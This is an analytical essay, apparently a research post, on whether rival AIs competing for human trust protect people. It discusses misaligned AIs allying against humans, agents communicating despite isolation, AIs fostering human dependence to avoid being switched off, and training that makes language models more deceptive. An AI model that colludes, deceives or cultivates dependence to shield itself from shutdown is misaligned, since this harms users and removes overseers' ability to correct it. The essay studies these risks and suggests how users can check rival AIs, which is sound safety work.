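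Three of his four restraints also work only if the AI would be worse off without what people produce. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that even an AI that is better than people at making zinc may gain by leaving the zinc to them, because its computing power may have more valuable uses. This works if people use nothing the AI could use itself, but they use land, water and electricity. If a field feeds a miner who produces 1 ton of zinc a year, and machines on the same field could produce 5, an AI that controls the field loses 4 tons a year by leaving the miner there. Mohseni points out that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

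*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws a similar contrast from ecology. A predator has a reason not to hunt its prey to extinction, because it needs them for food, but an invasive species that takes over another's role has no such reason. Developers are designing AIs to do what people do now, so the invasive species may be the better comparison. Thompson's argument is strongest for the years when AIs are already hard to punish but still depend on people's work.

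### Who makes the last offer

Even if people have something to offer, the AIs may offer each other more. In the 2023 post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues that mutually hostile AIs could still unite against people because they could talk to each other faster and more often than to us. He also finds it plausible that AIs would inspect each other's code or predict each other's choices, but he thinks the argument works without that.

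Ruthenis tells the story of a tribe whose territory attracts two industrial nations that hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. A clever member of the tribe meets each side in turn, leaks a little of what the other has said, and offers to lead one of them into a trap in exchange for protection. The offer is sensible, and the chosen side considers it. But before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its enemy many times and hints at the tribe's offer to win a minor point. The enemy grows suspicious, which makes the trap less useful, and then makes the chosen side a better offer. The two nations divide the territory.

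The bidding in the valley can go the same way. If A and B plan to split the prize evenly, the residents can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer B 65 and keep 35. Someone can always beat the latest offer, so the result depends on who makes the last offer before two parties commit. If the AIs can exchange a thousand offers between town meetings, they can probably ensure that one of them makes the last offer.

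One commenter on the post objected that rival colonizers mostly raced and fought one another while tribes picked sides. The commenter thought some tribes did much better than others partly because of which ally they chose. Ruthenis asked how often the colonized had ended up better off by playing both sides.

The same commenter made what may be a stronger objection, that AIs which care about people at least a little would form a coalition around them, and the misaligned AIs would then have to form their own. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly compare people to small states, which they say can often exert influence as members of a larger coalition. If the 5 units in the valley belonged to an AI that cared about the residents, that AI could bargain as quickly as A and B. But the residents would then depend on its loyalty, and it would be a kingmaker only while A and B were nearly equal.

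Another commenter thought that people could prevent such bargaining by giving AIs only short tasks, with no memory of earlier ones. That would help if companies were willing to give up long-running agents. It might still fail, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to communicate even though they were supposed to work in isolation.

People could also use AI negotiators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI diplomats could arrange deals between rivals who couldn't otherwise agree, for instance because each has secrets that would weaken its position if revealed. That might bring the residents into negotiations in time, but it would also make a deal between A and B easier.

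### Native nations between Britain and France

In eastern North America, many Native nations lived between two rival empires. According to the historian Michael Oberg in *Native Peoples and the Fall of European Empires*, the colonizers seldom wanted war with these nations because they could reach their goals most cheaply with Native help. A hostile nation wouldn't trade and might turn to the other European power.

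France and Britain tried to make the kind of deal Ruthenis describes. In 1686 their kings agreed that their American colonies would stay at peace even if the two countries fought in Europe, and that neither would help Native nations at war with the other. The rivals could negotiate this agreement but couldn't bind themselves to it, and it collapsed within three years, when war broke out.

For decades afterward, Native nations had leverage. Newberry Library's *Native Nations in an Age of Empire and Revolution, 1750-1783* describes how Algonquian-speaking peoples around the Great Lakes kept a delicate balance between the two powers in the first half of the eighteenth century, often playing one off against the other. It draws on the historian Richard White, who called this world of mutual accommodation the "middle ground". When the Seven Years' War began in the 1750s, both empires fought alongside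 Native allies. In *The Uprising*, the historian Jim Ambuske says that such alliances had enabled New France to survive and that Indigenous peoples decided the outcome of the war in North America.

The Lenape (Delaware) helped decide the war between Britain and France in North America. Journal of the American Revolution's *The Lenape Origins of an Independent America* recounts how they gave up their alliance with France and made peace with Britain in the Treaty of Easton in 1758. The next month, the French abandoned Fort Duquesne, at what is now Pittsburgh. Britain had promised to keep settlers out of the lands to the west, but it built a larger fort on the site. By 1760 it had conquered New France. In the 1763 Treaty of Paris, France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi, including land that belonged to Native nations that had no part in the negotiations.

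Britain no longer had to compete with a rival for Native allies. Many British officers and colonists regarded the western lands as conquered territory, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *On the Precipice*. In 1763 the Lenape, the Odawa under Pontiac, and several other nations went to war. They captured nine British forts, besieged two more and killed nearly 300 soldiers, by Macmillan's account. But Pontiac couldn't bring France back into the war, and he lifted his siege of Detroit that autumn.

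The nations still had the second kind of leverage in Mohseni's model, the ability to make conflict expensive. Britain forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians in the Royal Proclamation of 1763 and distributed gifts to keep the peace. But Macmillan's *The American Promise* points out that the proclamation only "reserved" the land to Native peoples as hunting grounds and avoided saying that they owned it.

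Before 1760, the empires kept competing for Native allies instead of uniting against them, which counts against Ruthenis. But the case supports a different worry about kingmakers, because the Lenape's peace with Britain helped eliminate the rival that had made their friendship valuable. Similarly, the residents in the valley example lose their leverage as soon as one AI has a majority.

The residents would probably have less bargaining power than the Native nations had with the British and French. Those empires needed allies who knew the forests and could fight there, and messages from London or Paris took weeks to cross the ocean, so the Native nations often had better local knowledge and faster communication. The AIs would be faster than the residents and might know the valley better. The Native nations also had many separate governments, so the British could make peace with them one at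 a time, and an AI could do the same with a divided town.

Mohseni advises people to use their leverage to bind AIs to future terms while people can still halt the development of AIs that don't need them. Terms negotiated later will reflect the AIs' greater strength. The value of such a promise can also depend on whether the party that made it stays in power, as the Royal Proclamation shows. In Canada, where the Crown stayed in power, First Nations still base land claims on the proclamation. South of the border, the colonists it had restrained won their independence in 1783, and the peace treaty made no provision for Britain's Native allies.

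## How rival AIs compete for human trust

Residents who can decide which AI wins will hear from both. Agent A might warn them that agent B's new plant leaks, and B might answer with an engineer's report showing that it doesn't. If each AI exposes the other's false claims, the residents end up well informed. But if the more persuasive AI wins whether or not its claims are true, both have a reason to make false claims.

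### Advisers whose biases cancel

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) works out when a person can do well by consulting several AIs, none of which shares her goals. In its model, a user named Alice has to choose an action without knowing all the facts. The AIs know more than she does, and each has preferences about which action she takes. Developers fix how each AI will answer before Alice asks anything, much as they fix a model's behavior at release. Alice knows how each AI tends to answer, questions them and then acts.

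Let u be the value of an outcome to Alice and U₁ to Uₖ its value to each of *k* AIs, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition is that some weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and together adding to 1, and some constant c satisfy

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. In words, some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, shifted by a constant, always comes within a small error ε of Alice's own. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull. No single AI has to come close to u, and Alice doesn't need to know the weights.

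Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AIs that favor particular companies' drugs. Suppose one AI belongs to the maker of drug P and another to the maker of drug Q. Both want the patient to do well, but each adds 0.1 for its own company's drug and subtracts 0.1 for the competitor's. An operation that neither company sells would help this patient most, but the doctor doesn't know that. With invented numbers:

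| Treatment | Value to the patient (u) | Value to P's AI (u + b) | Value to Q's AI (u − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug P | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Drug Q | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Operation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The average of the two AIs' values is exactly u, so ε is 0. If the doctor is about to prescribe drug P, Q's AI gains by telling her about the operation, because it values the operation at 0.7 and drug P at 0.5. If she is about to prescribe drug Q, P's AI gains by telling her, so she hears about the operation either way.

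The general proof uses the same idea. In equilibrium, no AI would gain by switching to the answers that a perfectly aligned AI would give, so the weighted average of the AIs' utilities wouldn't rise if one of them switched. Because that average tracks Alice's utility to within ε, her utility is at most 2ε lower than it would be with a perfectly aligned AI. If ε is 0.02, the difference is at most 0.04.

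This argument needs Alice to respond in the same way whichever AI switches. Collina and colleagues prove three results that secure this, or something close to it, by different means:

| What the user does | What else has to hold | What she is sure to get |
|---|---|---|
| Questions every AI and makes the best possible use of the answers | An aligned AI could show her the best action | Within 2ε of what an aligned AI would give her |
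| States her honest estimates each round, then usually picks the action that looks best | Her own information helps less once she has the AIs' information | Within 2ε of the best possible result, less allowances for errors in her estimates and choices |
| Tests every AI, then uses only the one that serves her best | Nothing more | Within 2ε of what an aligned AI would give her |

The result for a user who states honest estimates seems the most realistic, but its guarantee is very loose. The formulas require about 180 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure that estimates for three possible actions are within 0.1 of the truth 95% of the time. Real conversations might reach that accuracy much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

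The AIs also have to take account of one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who values a correct verdict at 2 and a wrong one at 1, when the defendant has a two-thirds probability of being guilty. With no evidence she would convict, which is worth 5/3 on average. A prosecutor who thinks he is the only one speaking to her therefore has no reason to present evidence. A defense lawyer who thinks the same can present half of the guilty defendants exactly as he presents innocent ones, so that the judge sees an even chance of guilt and acquits. After hearing both lawyers, she still gets only 5/3 on average. If the prosecutor knew what the defense lawyer was doing, he would prove guilt wherever he could, and the judge would get the full 2.

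### How well a mix of AIs matches a person

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of AIs comes closer to people's preferences than the best single AI. For ethical judgments, they simulated the human by prompting GPT-4.1-mini to score 1,000 scenarios from right to wrong, and simulated 100 AIs by rewording that prompt. The best weighted combination of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI. For films, they used real viewers' average ratings instead, and the best combination cut the error by about 71% when the weights had to add to 1 and about 75% when they didn't.

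They then compared the answers of nine language models with those of individual Americans in opinion polls on subjects such as race, gender and climate. The best non-negative combination again beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

These tests measure average error, while the theorem requires a close match in every case. Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could arise by chance if developers aim at the user's values and miss in random directions. With three treatments and ten kinds of patient, 355 independently trained AIs, weighted equally, would be enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. But in the tests a simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single AI. The film result suggests that the AIs missed partly in the same direction, as we might expect from 100 versions of one model.

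In a separate simulation with up to six AIs, Alice's result in equilibrium never fell below the theorem's limit and was often well above it. Adding a second AI usually improved her result substantially.

### An interest that both AIs share

The condition also shows that competition can't fix an incentive that both AIs share. The following example isn't in the paper, but the formula implies it. Suppose both AIs also gain from keeping the patient dependent on AI. Either drug requires an AI to adjust the dose every week, while the operation ends the need for one. Let s be this extra value, with s = 0.3 for either drug and s = 0 for the operation. The AIs' utilities are now u + b + s and u − b + s.

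The biases toward particular drugs still cancel, but every weighted average that keeps u also keeps s. The constant c can't remove s, because s differs between the treatments. The smallest possible ε is 0.15, so the theorem only limits the doctor's loss to 0.3. That is more than the difference between the best and worst treatments, so the theorem no longer guarantees her anything.

P's AI now values drug P at 1.0 and drug Q at 0.7. Q's AI values P at 0.8 and Q at 0.9. Both still value the operation at 0.7, so neither gains by mentioning it, whichever drug the doctor is considering. They will still give her good evidence about which drug is better. If both were telling her everything, neither could hide the operation just by leaving it out, so honesty would also be stable. But both prefer that neither mention it.

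As with the lobbying in the town, the rival AIs' opposed aims cancel out, while their shared aim of making people depend on AIs adds up. Dependence gives AIs influence and protects their autonomy, since people who can't manage without AIs can't easily switch them off. If instrumental convergence holds, the misalignment that remains under this sort of competition would be toward shared ends like these.

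A third AI with the opposite interest would fix the problem. Suppose a health insurer, which pays for the weekly doses, runs an AI with the utility u − s. Giving the insurer's AI half the weight and each of the others a quarter yields u again, and the insurer's AI would tell the doctor about the operation. A real insurer would probably also favor cheap treatments that don't work, so the doctor would still need the drug companies' AIs.

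### When more persuaders reveal more

Outside AI, economists have studied whether competition between persuaders leaves people better informed. Courts rely on opposing lawyers, and one argument for free speech is that competing speakers bring out the truth. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can either increase or reduce the information people get. Rivals will reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, provided that, roughly, the evidence available to each persuader lets it add information without anyone's help.

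Suppose one AI knows which patients in a trial took a drug, and another knows which patients recovered. Neither list alone is evidence of whether the drug works, so neither AI has a reason to publish first, even if both would gain from publishing together. Competing AIs could therefore reveal less than colluding ones.

Even when the condition holds, rivals are only guaranteed to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, which may be less than the whole truth. Two AIs that both want to hide the operation would hide it if they colluded, so they could also reveal nothing about it as rivals.

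Competition is stronger if the AIs also want people to choose them. In Collina and colleagues' model, the AIs care only about what Alice does. In the example with dependence, Q's AI gets 0.8 if the doctor prescribes drug P and 0.7 if she operates. If becoming her trusted adviser were worth more than 0.1 to Q's AI, it would tell her about the operation. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models senders who compete for one person's business and finds that each reveals more as the number of senders grows, approaching full disclosure. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends Collina and colleagues' model to many users and finds that competition can force providers to reveal everything when they can tailor their answers to each user.

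An AI therefore has reason to act against the interests it shares with its rivals only when the trust it would win is worth more to it than the interest it gives up. To win a hospital as a customer, an AI might well reveal something about surgery that AIs find it convenient not to mention. It would have much less reason to tell the hospital how to manage without any AI, since it couldn't use the trust it won.

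### Training models to win an audience

In these models the user reasons perfectly and knows how each adviser behaves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when language models learn from an audience that can only go by what it reads. They had two small ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two versions of each message and said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages and, in one of two methods, also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

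The table shows the results of that method. GPT-4o judged which messages were deceptive, and human reviewers checked its accuracy.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
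| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behavior in the posts rose for both models. With either training method, nine of the ten measurements got worse, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and less deceptive. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material.

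The deception was still uncommon. Misleading sales pitches from Qwen rose from about nine in a thousand to about thirteen, and its win rate hardly changed. The audience was also mostly simulated, though real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The simulated customers never received the watch case, so they couldn't find out what it was made of. A seller who needs repeat business would be hurt when buyers found out, but a candidate who misleads voters the day before an election might not be.

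Agents that bid against each other for contracts show a similar pattern. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes agents that could rewrite their own instructions. They learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. But in *Evolving Deception* (2026), one group of strong models won 80% of bids when their instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when the instructions allowed it. They lied more often when allowed to, and moderate deception worked better. A rival AI competing for trust would therefore have reason to lie sparingly, which would make its lies harder to find.

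### How persuasive AI already is

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled people in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was human.

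AI moved opinions about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points and elite competitive debaters 8.3, even though the debaters had spent about eight paid hours researching the issues. The debaters reached only 9.7 after further coaching, in which they practiced against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by 7.

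The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

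That last finding is a problem for Collina and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that Alice draws the right conclusions from what she hears. But each participant talked to only one persuader, with nobody to point out the false claims, so the experiments don't show how people would judge two AIs that corrected each other.

Suppose, as a rough guess, that the effects of two equally persuasive AIs add. If agent A argues for giving the new plant's electricity to its own firm and agent B argues the opposite, a resident who hears both moves 13 points toward A's position and 13 points back. If both argue that officials no longer need an off switch, she moves 26 points toward agreeing. The real shift toward agreeing would probably be smaller, because the second AI would repeat many of the first one's arguments.

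Most of the effect also wears off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and the effect on donations had disappeared. One conversation is therefore unlikely to win lasting trust. An AI that talks to the residents every day could keep renewing its influence, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would do this.

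They also describe how influence can pass to someone outside the contest. If two rival campaigns use the same company's AI, neither gains an advantage, but the company can decide which positions its AI will argue for. A campaign manager who compares the two sides' messages wouldn't notice an argument the AI had refused to make for either.

### What users can do

Users can compare rival AIs' answers, ideally by showing each AI's answer to the others and asking what is wrong with it. Where the AIs disagree, users know to look for evidence. Agreement is less informative, because the AIs may share an interest or a mistake from similar training. Advice that goes against an AI's known interest deserves more weight, as when a drug company's AI recommends a competitor's drug.

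A separate AI can help with the checking. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), bargaining agents that learned only to get better deals became more deceptive, but an ordinary language model could detect the deception. A checker is least useful where it shares an interest with the AIs it checks.

Testing before choosing gives the user the strongest of the three guarantees because it needs no assumption about what she and the AIs know. A doctor could give each AI the records of former patients whose outcomes she knows and see which recommendations would have served them best. She should include patients who did best without further treatment, since an interest in dependence would show in those cases. The test is unreliable if an AI can recognize it and behave better than usual, or if the developer changes the AI afterward.

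The ability to switch keeps the test meaningful after the doctor has chosen an AI. To switch, she needs patient records that another company's software can read and a contract she can end. If she can move from P's AI to Q's, she can punish an AI for favoring its own drug. But she can punish both for keeping patients dependent only if she can also treat patients without either of them. To preserve that option, a hospital has to keep paying doctors to practice work that the AIs would do more cheaply.
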